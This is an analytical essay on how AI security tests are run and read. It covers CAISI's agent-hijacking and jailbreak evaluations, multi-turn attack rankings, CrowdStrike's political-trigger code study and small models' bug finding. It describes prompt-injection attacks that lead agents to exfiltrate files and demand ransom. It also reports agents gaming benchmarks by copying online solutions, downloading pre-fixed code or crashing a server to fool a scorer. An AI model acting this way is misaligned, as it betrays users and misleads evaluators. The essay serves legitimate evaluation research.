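Results can also mislead if a test defines success too narrowly. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used models to grade whether each response fully complied, and separately counted relevant keywords to measure detail. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's responses to cyber requests less detailed. A tester who counted only compliance could therefore report a successful attack when the attacker had received a vaguer answer. CAISI's own measure was also limited, since it did not check whether the biology answers were accurate.

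### Repeated and adapted attacks

CAISI had already shown how much the number of attempts matters. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment with an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team gave the agent ordinary office tasks and hid instructions in the material it read. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks' average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt each to 80% with 25.

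If every attack had had the same independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would have succeeded practically every time. The average reached only 80% because some attacks nearly always work and others almost never do, and repeating the second kind rarely helps. This is why the formula with 392 attempts gives an upper limit more than a forecast, and why CAISI recommends reporting each malicious task separately. An average also gives a harmless email the same weight as a stolen file.

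The number of attempts also changes comparisons between models. At the possible rates of 60% per attempt for DeepSeek and 5% for the American models, the ratio is 12. If an attacker could make 25 independent attempts, the rates would be about 100% and 72%, and the ratio would shrink to 1.4. The attacks would not be fully independent in practice, so the real change would be smaller, but "12 times as likely" would still depend on the number of attempts. The rate after many attempts matters more to a company whose agent reads thousands of emails from outside.

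Adapting the attack made an even larger difference. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the same Claude model. CAISI then worked with testers from Britain's AI Security Institute to design attacks for that model, developing them on some of the tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. A test that relies on well-known attacks may therefore mostly measure whether a developer has defended against those attacks, which could partly explain the 8% in the DeepSeek evaluation.

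A later competition supports this caution. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Being hijackable therefore does not distinguish a model from its rivals, but the models differed sharply in how often it happened. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round, so a tester who collects attacks from a weak model may underestimate how vulnerable a strong one is.

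### The Chinese models that followed

CAISI went on to evaluate other Chinese models, with a different mix of tests each time.

| Model | Published | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | After the model's release in November 2025 | Ability in cyber tasks, software, science and mathematics | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability in five fields, and cost | About eight months behind the leading American models |
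| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Ability, hijacking, jailbreaks and other safeguards | Mixed, but probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026, with Britain's AI Security Institute | Ability in cyber tasks | Well below the leading models, but above GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | September 2026 | Ability in cyber tasks | The most capable open-weight model for such tasks |

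Only the GLM-5.2 assessment examines the DeepSeek test's question in detail, and its result was quite different. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, with four malicious tasks hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. The best of these attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI sensibly qualifies this second result with "probably", because the test used only one malicious task and one kind of hiding place. A company that still applied the 2025 figure to Chinese models in general would misjudge GLM-5.2.

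GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it, as an agent, to build a working attack from a known flaw. Both tests measure resistance to misuse, but the attackers' goals differ, and so do the refusal rates. The first of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions therefore applies even within a single report.

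Official evaluations can also be small. The safeguard benchmark had 30 requests, fewer than Cisco's 50. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited what the two institutes could run, so the overall estimate of its cyber ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The model also made ten attempts to attack a simulated company network. NIST reports that it succeeded once, while two leading models succeeded six and seven times. The difference between one success in ten and six in ten is just short of statistical significance. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and noted the wider margin of error, caveats that blog posts seldom include.

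Developers of competing models also publish such tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so the comparison needs an outside check before a buyer relies on it. CAISI's assessment supports the post's description of GLM-5.3 as highly capable at cyber tasks, but that is a separate question from how well its safeguards work.

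### What the institute adds

The GLM-5.2 report shows what a reader gains from a well-resourced tester. CAISI lists the number of requests and jailbreaks, the settings, and the computers it used, and reports the result of each test separately. As with DeepSeek V4, it hosted the model itself and reproduced some of the developer's published scores. It warns that developers' own services may give different results, especially in security tests, and it tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. In mathematics it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and found scores 5 to 10% lower without it. Cisco's post doesn't give readers comparable information for judging whether the set-up affected the scores.

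Some of CAISI's benchmarks, including its main hijacking test, are private. This stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions or the grading, whereas anyone can look up Cisco's requests in HarmBench. A buyer has to trust CAISI's work on these benchmarks without being able to check it, though the institute's record of documentation is a reason for that trust.

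### Which models stand for America

However well a test is documented, its results depend on which models it compares. The 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with "US models" mixes at least three differences: the country, whether anyone can download the model, and whether the developer's filters were on. For a company that wants to run a model on its own computers, the relevant comparison was between R1-0528 and gpt-oss, the only American model in the test that it could download. NIST's announcement gives no separate security figure for gpt-oss. In Cisco's test, the American open-weight model Llama had done about as badly as R1, so nationality alone is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's results.

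In the security tests for the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI left the American developers' filters on and added none to the Chinese models. This is a fair comparison between buying access to an American model and hosting a Chinese one without further protection, but not between the models' own training. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with those filters off, which the public cannot get. A reader who combines the best capability scores with the best security scores is therefore describing a product that isn't for sale.

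Cost comparisons depend just as much on which American model is chosen. In 2025 NIST announced that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. For DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, CAISI published its rule for choosing the American model. It excluded models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per unit of text. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

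The choice of benchmarks can shift a model's apparent lag by months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it matched one released eight months earlier. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which protects well against picking favourable ones. Few small evaluations do this, even though it requires no extra resources.

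### A tester with a political task

CAISI is independent of DeepSeek but not neutral. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests measured how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, and the announcement mentions no equivalent test for American government narratives.

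The centre has since been renamed, and its tasks include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, after the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.

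Politics may affect which models the centre tests, which results it puts first and what it leaves out, but it doesn't change a measured rate. Two later results suggest that the centre still publishes findings that don't suit the political message: DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival on most benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI goes well beyond what results from seven models can support. A buyer can use the 94% figure without accepting that conclusion, much as they can use Cisco's results without taking its advice to buy guardrails.

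### Errors in the standard tests

An institute's results are also subject to the faults of the benchmarks it uses. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks led by the University of Oxford, found that many did not clearly define what they were meant to measure, and that only about 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. By that standard, Cisco's failure to give a margin of error was ordinary.

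Agents can also cheat, which Hamin and Edelman define in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester has implemented it. They report that CAISI searched the records of its past tests and found that some agents had looked up the answers. In Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found published solutions online and submitted the secret text they contained. In SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to repair real software, OpenAI's o3 downloaded a newer version of the software that already contained the repair.

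Other agents fooled the scoring program. In CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through a particular known flaw. In one task, the agent had to use the flaw to make the server hang, but GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The program recorded a success because the server was unresponsive.

Successful cheating was rare in most of the tests. Hamin and Edelman put it at 0.3% of records for Cybench, about the same for SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% for CVE-Bench. These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed cases. CAISI found online solutions to Cybench puzzles only in the records of o3 and GPT-5, and the models it names as getting round the intended flaw in CVE-Bench are all American. The records held different numbers of runs for different models, so we can't tell from them which model cheats most. NIST had reported that the best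 American model solved over 20% more cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Cheating may have slightly inflated that lead, but a few per cent of false successes would not erase it.

CAISI found these problems in its own work and published them two months after the DeepSeek evaluation. Outsiders sometimes find such problems first. EVMBench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, tests whether agents can find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits such contracts, checked the benchmark's answers and found that some of the flaws listed as serious were not valid. A model would lose a point for correctly ignoring one of these and gain one by flagging everything. Finding these errors required someone who knew smart contracts to read the answers one by one, which a small firm can do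 as well as an institute. Running EVMBench more often or on more models could not have revealed them.

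## When wording and conversation length change the ranking

Even a benchmark with correct answers can rank models differently depending on how the tester phrases the requests and whether the attacker can continue after a refusal. Two security companies have run large tests of these effects: Cisco compared single prompts with whole conversations, and CrowdStrike added politically sensitive words to ordinary coding tasks. Both tests used far more prompts than Cisco's 2025 test of DeepSeek R1, so their weaknesses are mostly in their design.

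### Fifteen models, tested two ways

In May 2026, Conley and Chang published results for 15 closed models from five companies, counting Grok 4.1 Fast twice because they tested it with reasoning on and off. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. In a second test, the attacker could react to the model's answers over several turns, for example by reframing a refused request or escalating gradually. This test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The table gives the attack success rates, sorted by the second test.

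| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | ≈9.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (OpenAI) | ≈9.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | ≈2.6% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 2.2–3.6% | 13.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2–3.6% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 3.6% | 16.2% |
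| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.2% | 88.3% |

The figures marked ≈ are derived from combined scores on Cisco's public leaderboard, as reported in Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the table shows the range for all the Claude models.

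Nova 2 Lite moved furthest, from 12th place on single prompts to first in conversations. GPT-5.4 dropped from the top five to tenth, while its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, rose from eighth and ninth to third and fourth. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose the most, by 55 points, and Nova Lite's fell the most, by 35 points.

Nova 2 Lite's first place is uncertain. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 7 points even if all 466 attacks on each model count as independent. Attacks within one conversation probably resemble one another, so the true interval is wider. But the reversal between Nova 2 Lite and GPT-5.4 is real. GPT-5.4 beat Nova 2 Lite by 31 points on single prompts but trailed it by 17 points in conversations, and the interval for the second gap is about 7 to 27 points even with an effective sample size of only 97 per model.

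Averaging the two tests hides such reversals. Cisco's leaderboard weights both tests equally in its combined score. By that formula, Gemini 3 Pro would score 54.3 out of 100 and Nova Lite 53.8, although Gemini did much better on single prompts and Nova Lite did much better in conversations.

### More than a difference in length

Success rates against all three Nova models fell by 26 to 35 points when the attacker had several turns instead of one. An attacker with several turns, like one with many prompts, should do at least as well as one with a single try if the goals, opening prompts and judge are the same. The two tests must therefore differ in something besides length. The idea that longer conversations weaken some models' resistance and make others more careful can't fully explain the results.

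One likely difference is the choice of prompts. Conley and Chang say that Cisco's team balanced breadth against prompts with high success rates when it assembled its collection. A single-prompt attack has to succeed in one message, whereas a gradual attack may open with something harmless. The researchers rightly call their design comparative, not causal, though they write in their subtitle that closed models "collapse under iterative pressure". To isolate the effect of length, a tester could report the success rate after each turn of the same conversations. Conley and Chang cite a study closer to this design, in which Singhania and colleagues found models 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one.

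The comparison between Grok's two modes is cleaner, since the model and the tests were the same. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate from 88% to 43% in conversations and from 34% to 24% on single prompts. So a buyer who knows only that a supplier uses "Grok 4.1 Fast" can't tell which results apply.

Cisco also suggested in its summary that wide gaps between the tests were more common among developers that publicly emphasize capability, and narrow gaps among those that emphasize safety. Five companies are too few to support this, and the gap differed even between two OpenAI models, at 22 points for GPT-5.4 and less than 3 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

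In *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang overstates the case by telling Help Net Security that single-prompt scores describe "scenarios that attackers don't use". Someone who hides instructions in an invoice may get only one message past a company's agent and never see the reply. For that company, a single-prompt test is closer to the real attack, although it would need to test for hijacking rather than jailbreaks. A multi-turn test better matches a public chatbot that lets strangers argue with it for an hour.

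### Political words in coding prompts

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike changed only a few words of the system prompt across 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and databases. The original prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers added a kind of organization, a place or group, or both to that sentence, which gave them 121 versions, including the unchanged one. They ran each task five times with each version, for 30,250 responses per model. They ran the full R1 model from its downloaded files, without DeepSeek's filters.

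R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, the highest CrowdStrike reports. That is an increase of 8 percentage points, or 43% relative to the baseline. CrowdStrike called it "almost 50%", and VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, dropped the "almost". A reader who saw only the headline could easily think that half of the code was flawed.

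CrowdStrike compared R1 with a smaller version of R1 and two Western open models, which it identifies only by size (70 and 120 billion parameters) and by whether they reason. The smaller R1 often reacted more strongly than the full one. CrowdStrike gives the Western models' baselines but not their rates with the political words, so we can't tell how much less they reacted, if at all. It reports that they almost always wrote code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, whereas R1 refused 45% of the time.

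CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek trained R1 to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that this training led the model to associate certain names with bad behaviour in general. It considers deliberate sabotage unlikely and says it lacks the information to determine the cause. More ordinary explanations are also possible.

One possible explanation is chance. Each wording has 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at baseline. If the responses were independent, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 16 percentage points. With 120 altered wordings, chance alone would produce an increase this large once or twice on average. CrowdStrike says that several of the political additions had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't name the test or mention a correction for the number of comparisons. Comparing the same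 tasks in pairs would be more precise, as would pooling all the wordings that mention Tibet. If the rate rose for banks and hospitals in Tibet as well as for control systems, chance would be a poor explanation.

The words may also have mattered for a non-political reason. The prompt about a control system in Tibet adds both the system and the place to the baseline, and CrowdStrike gives no rate for a control system alone. Odd additions could also make a prompt less coherent, and *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models write more vulnerable code as prompts become less clear, complete and consistent. But CrowdStrike also used neutral additions, such as a retail company, and if only the sensitive additions had an effect, that would count against incoherence as the explanation.

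Refusals could distort the results for Falun Gong in particular. If R1 refused mainly the tasks it usually handles securely, the remaining code would look less secure even if the way the model writes code had not changed.

The model that scored the code is another possible source of error. One person checked 85 of its scores and found that it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, so its 9% error rate is about as large as the effect. Errors that were equally common for both kinds of prompt would tend to shrink the gap, but if the model scored code mentioning Tibet more strictly, it could create one. CrowdStrike doesn't report the model's accuracy separately for each kind of prompt.

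The evidence justifies a company testing R1 with its own system prompt, as CrowdStrike advises, but is too weak to establish that the effect has a political cause. CrowdStrike also cautions that the trigger words don't always produce insecure code.

### Two kinds of spread

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results vary between different wordings of the same request, while run-to-run randomness is how much they vary when the same wording is repeated. A tester who sends each wording only once can't separate the two. Suppose a model complies with a request 40% of the time regardless of wording. If the tester tries five wordings once each, two might succeed and three fail, and the tester might wrongly conclude that those two wordings are dangerous.

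*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the two spreads separately. For each question, it takes the standard deviation of the answers over ten repeats of one wording, and then over 30 wordings at temperature 0. If a tester averages *R* repeats of each wording, the relation between the two is roughly

observed variance between wordings = true variance between wordings + run-to-run variance / *R*.

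More repeats shrink only the last term, which can be large. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in models' outputs to repeats alone.

An invented example shows how wording can change a ranking. The percentages are the true attack success rates for two models, so run-to-run randomness does not affect them.

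| Wording | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 26% | A |
| 2 | 30% | 22% | B |
| 3 | 21% | 27% | A |
| 4 | 29% | 24% | B |
| 5 | 22% | 26% | A |
| Average | 24% | 25% | A, barely |

A tester who uses wording 1 will find that A is safer by about 8 points, and one who uses wording 2 will find the reverse. Sending more requests in the same wording doesn't fix this. With 50 requests in wording 1, the margin of error for the gap is about 16 points, so readers can at least see that the result is uncertain. With 5,000 requests, the margin is 1.6 points, and the tester will be almost certain that A has an 8-point advantage, even though the average across the five wordings is 1 point.

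In general, if a tester divides *N* different requests per model among *V* wordings, the variance of the measured gap is

(variance between wordings) / *V* + (variance between requests) / *N*.

With one wording, the first term stays the same however large *N* becomes. In the example, the gap varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 7 points. Sending 1,000 requests in one wording gives a standard error of 7.3 points, and splitting the same requests evenly across five wordings reduces it to 3.7 points.

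This formula is a simplified version of one in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). The full version also has terms for judges, temperature and repeats. Messing found that ordinary confidence intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items grows, because the intervals shrink around a result that still depends on the tester's choices.

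### How much wording matters in practice

The first studies of this problem measured accuracy rather than security. In 2023, the ReCode benchmark showed that code models gave worse answers when prompts were changed in ways that kept their meaning. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could move a model's accuracy by 76 points. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones are still sensitive to such changes.

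The clearest evidence for code security comes from *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026). The researchers changed single letters, groups of three letters or whole words in prompts for three open coding models. At temperature 0, three repeats of the same prompt gave different verdicts in only 2 of 324 cases, so randomness can't explain most of the changes in verdict. In one case, a stray "V" after "otherwise" led a model to leave out the check that stops a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder. However, most changes to most words had no effect, and the researchers did not test the leading closed models.

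The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the ranking. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to HarmBench's 400 tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them under 12 sets of instructions that shared the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13% to 38%, though it ranked as the least safe model under all 12. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one set of instructions (27% against 19%) and a slightly lower one under another (15% against 17%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was grading its own responses in this comparison, which is a further reason for caution.

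Much of this instability comes from copyright tasks, where the harmful rate moved by 40 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4. Cisco's fifty-prompt test didn't include copyright, so it probably had less of this problem. In Messing's analysis of a different safety benchmark, the choice of judge model explained 44% of the variance, and the wording of the judge's instructions explained less than 0.5% by itself. But another 12% came from judges reacting differently to the same wording, so a change in wording that barely affects one judge may still affect another.

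Question format can also matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared multiple-choice with open-ended questions and found gaps in measured safety ranging from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Claude Opus. Part of the gap may come from grading, since a model graded the open-ended answers but not the multiple-choice ones.

Paraphrasing a prompt often lowers scores less than adding typos does. In *Brittlebench*, a test of general ability, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that typos and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points on average, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 the figures were 9.3 and 5.7. A single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. They ran each prompt only once, so some of these ranking changes may be due to run-to-run randomness. Many may also be swaps between models with nearly equal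 scores.

Rewording has no detectable effect on some tests. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models questions such as whether to bring a dog or a painting out of the rain first. Paraphrasing 262 of the questions produced no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living being first. Evaluators therefore have to measure sensitivity to wording for each test, and a small pilot with a few wordings will usually show whether it is a problem.

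Such a pilot works only if the wordings mean the same thing. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that open models wrote more vulnerable code when the researchers removed parts of a prompt that expressed conditions or safeguards. Developers should know this, but removing a safety requirement changes the task as well as the wording.

### When one fixed wording is fair

Testing with a single wording compares models fairly only if the wording affects their scores about equally. Testers often defend the practice on the grounds that every model faces the same wording, but each score combines the model's average across wordings, the wording's effect on all models, and its extra effect on that model. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes only the shared effect, so the extra effects can still distort the comparison.

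In the invented table, wording 2 raises A's rate and lowers B's compared with wording 1, so it happens to suit B even though both models face the same prompt. If wording 2 raised both rates by 10 points, the comparison would be fair, though both rates would be too high.

Some evidence suggests that the shared effect is often the larger one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing lowered models' scores but largely preserved their order. Rankings based on large gaps are also fairly safe. Different wording might have changed the size of the 74-point gap between R1 and o1-preview in Cisco's 2025 test, but it probably wouldn't have reversed it. The defence is weakest for models ranked close together, which are also the ones a buyer is most likely to choose between.

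A fixed wording is also the right choice when a company will use exactly that wording. A company that sends every invoice to a model with the same instructions doesn't need to know how the model would behave under 30 others. It should test those instructions on many invoices, and repeat the test if it edits the instructions.

Attackers, however, choose their own wording. The average over wordings is a poor guide to the risk from someone who keeps rephrasing a request until it works, so a company facing such people should look at the worst result as well. In the invented table, A has the lower average, but the most effective wording succeeds 30% of the time against A and 27% against B, so B is the safer choice against an attacker who has found the most effective wording for each model.

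## Small models and the bugs that made Claude Mythos famous

In tests of security work, the amount of code a model sees can change the result as much as the wording of the request. This was central to a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Within days, the security firm AISLE, which sells a system for finding software flaws, reported that small open models could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had shown those models only the flawed functions, while Mythos had searched whole projects.

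Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's method in a post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave Mythos a project's source code and a running copy of the program, and asked it, in effect, to find a vulnerability. Mythos first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then worked down the list, one file each, running the program to test suspected flaws. A tool that detects invalid memory access helped rule out false alarms. On the operating system OpenBSD, about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

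### Three tests of small models

Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, reported three tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. In the first, he gave more than 25 models a short Java program from a public set of security exercises. The program seems to put a user's input straight into a database query, which would be a classic flaw, but it discards the input before the query runs. A model passed if it noticed that the input was discarded.

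Fort concluded that small, cheap models outperformed large ones, but his full results support this only weakly. GPT-OSS-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time, was right, and Qwen3 32B was right in three of four tries. But most of the other small models failed, including GPT-OSS-120b, Gemma 4 31B and the smallest versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Among the larger models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 were right every time. The grading is also inconsistent. Fort writes that every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 failed, but his table gives partial or borderline credit to three of them.

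The second test used Anthropic's main example, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The faulty function copies data into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fits. Fort gave eight models this function alone and told them that it handles network data whose length the sender controls. All eight found the flaw in a single try.

In the third test, the same eight models received the function containing the old OpenBSD flaw. This flaw is much subtler because it depends on several conditions that look harmless separately. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw, and it proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had found the FreeBSD flaw, declared the code secure. Fort acknowledges that his prompts often contained hints, such as "consider wraparound behavior", which points to one of the conditions.

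One full success in one try is compatible with a true success rate of about 21% or higher. The programmer antirez tried the OpenBSD flaw on weak models and doubted that they understood it at all. In his attempts, they identified a missing check and some risky arithmetic, but not why the two were dangerous together. A grader who looks only for the right keywords would count such an answer as a success. Fort's transcript of GPT-OSS-120b appears to go further, but a single hinted run doesn't show how often the model would do that well.

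### What isolating a function changes

Giving a model a flawed function tests whether it can recognize a flaw that someone has already located, but a company checking its own code needs to find out where the flaws are. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter likened the two tasks to looking for a needle in a haystack and looking for a needle with "two pieces of straw", with the pre-selected function being the easier case.

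In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) report that the OpenBSD function takes up 179 lines of a 4,461-line file. They tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos, giving them the right file but no hints about the flaw, and ran each model three times per flaw. Only six of the 54 attempts found the flaw in question, five of them by GPT-5.5. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2, which had recognized the FreeBSD flaw when AISLE gave it the isolated function, missed that flaw in all three attempts.

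The models proposed 53 flaws in the 54 attempts, and most of the wrong answers were plausible problems elsewhere in the same file. Some of these may be real flaws, since David and Gervais scored only whether an answer matched the known one. For the same reason, they couldn't estimate how often the models raise false alarms, and they recommend adding sound code to future tests. It is unclear which model achieved the sixth success. They credit Claude Opus 4.7, but the snapshot they list dates from May 2025 and belongs to the older Opus 4.

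Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, published the clearest comparison between giving models a whole file and giving them only the flawed function. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models eight times each on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, first with the whole file and then with the function alone. Given the whole file, the models identified the right function as their main finding in only one of 40 runs for OpenBSD and two of 40 for FreeBSD. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file runs but identified at least two of the flaw's three components in every run with the function alone.

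Semgrep concluded that none of the models could find the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". This conclusion depends partly on its strict grading. Fort gave credit for finding the FreeBSD overflow, but for full marks Semgrep also required a model to state the relevant size limit or how far the data could overflow. However, Semgrep gave some credit for naming the right function even when it had shown the model only one function.

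Fort accepts that his results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a search without help, but argues that a well-designed scaffold isolates suspicious code anyway. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* partly supports him. In its tests, each model divided a file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk. The faulty FreeBSD function was chunk 30 of 42. Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw three times but never the OpenBSD one. So a model can isolate the function without help, at least once someone has chosen the file. Vidoc does not report how many false alarms a company would also have to check from the other 41 chunks.

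### The repaired function

AISLE's FreeBSD and OpenBSD tests contained only flawed code, so a model that flagged everything would have passed both. Soon after Fort published them, an outsider, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test". On 9 April he added results for six models, each run three times on both the flawed and repaired versions.

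| Model | Flagged the flawed version | Flagged the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

In these runs, the models' sensitivity was 100%, but their specificity was only 33%. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged both versions every time, so their alarms gave no evidence of whether the flaw was there. Most false alarms came from the mistaken idea that the data's length could be negative.

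Fort described GPT-OSS-120b as perfectly reliable in both directions in these runs. It raised no false alarms in three tries, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate still extends to 56%. All 36 responses concern the same function, so the totals are a poor estimate of how the models would do on other code.

A repaired function is an unusually hard test because it can differ from the flawed one by a single check. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had a small model score flawed functions, their repaired versions, and unrelated sound functions. A randomly chosen flawed function scored higher than an unrelated sound one 73% of the time, but higher than a repaired one only 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Six other small models did about as badly on repaired code. Models' explanations are no more reliable than their scores. In *Beyond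 True or False* (2026), fewer than 30% of models' responses reasoned correctly about both versions of the same code.

### Why rare flaws produce so many false alarms

False alarms matter so much because most code is sound. The base rate is the share of functions that are flawed before anyone tests them. Together with sensitivity and specificity, it determines how many alarms are real:

share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

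Suppose that one function in 1,000 is flawed, and that a model behaves as the six did on average. It flags the flawed function, along with two-thirds of the 999 sound ones, or 666. Only one of the 667 alarms is real, and a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 110 hours to check them all.

The true figure for ordinary code is probably better, since most sound functions resemble the flawed one less than its repaired version does. But a much lower false-alarm rate doesn't solve the problem. At one setting, the small model tested by De Wachter and colleagues flagged only 6% of unrelated sound functions, but it also flagged only 15% of flawed ones. If one function in 1,000 were flawed, about one in 400 of its alarms would be real.

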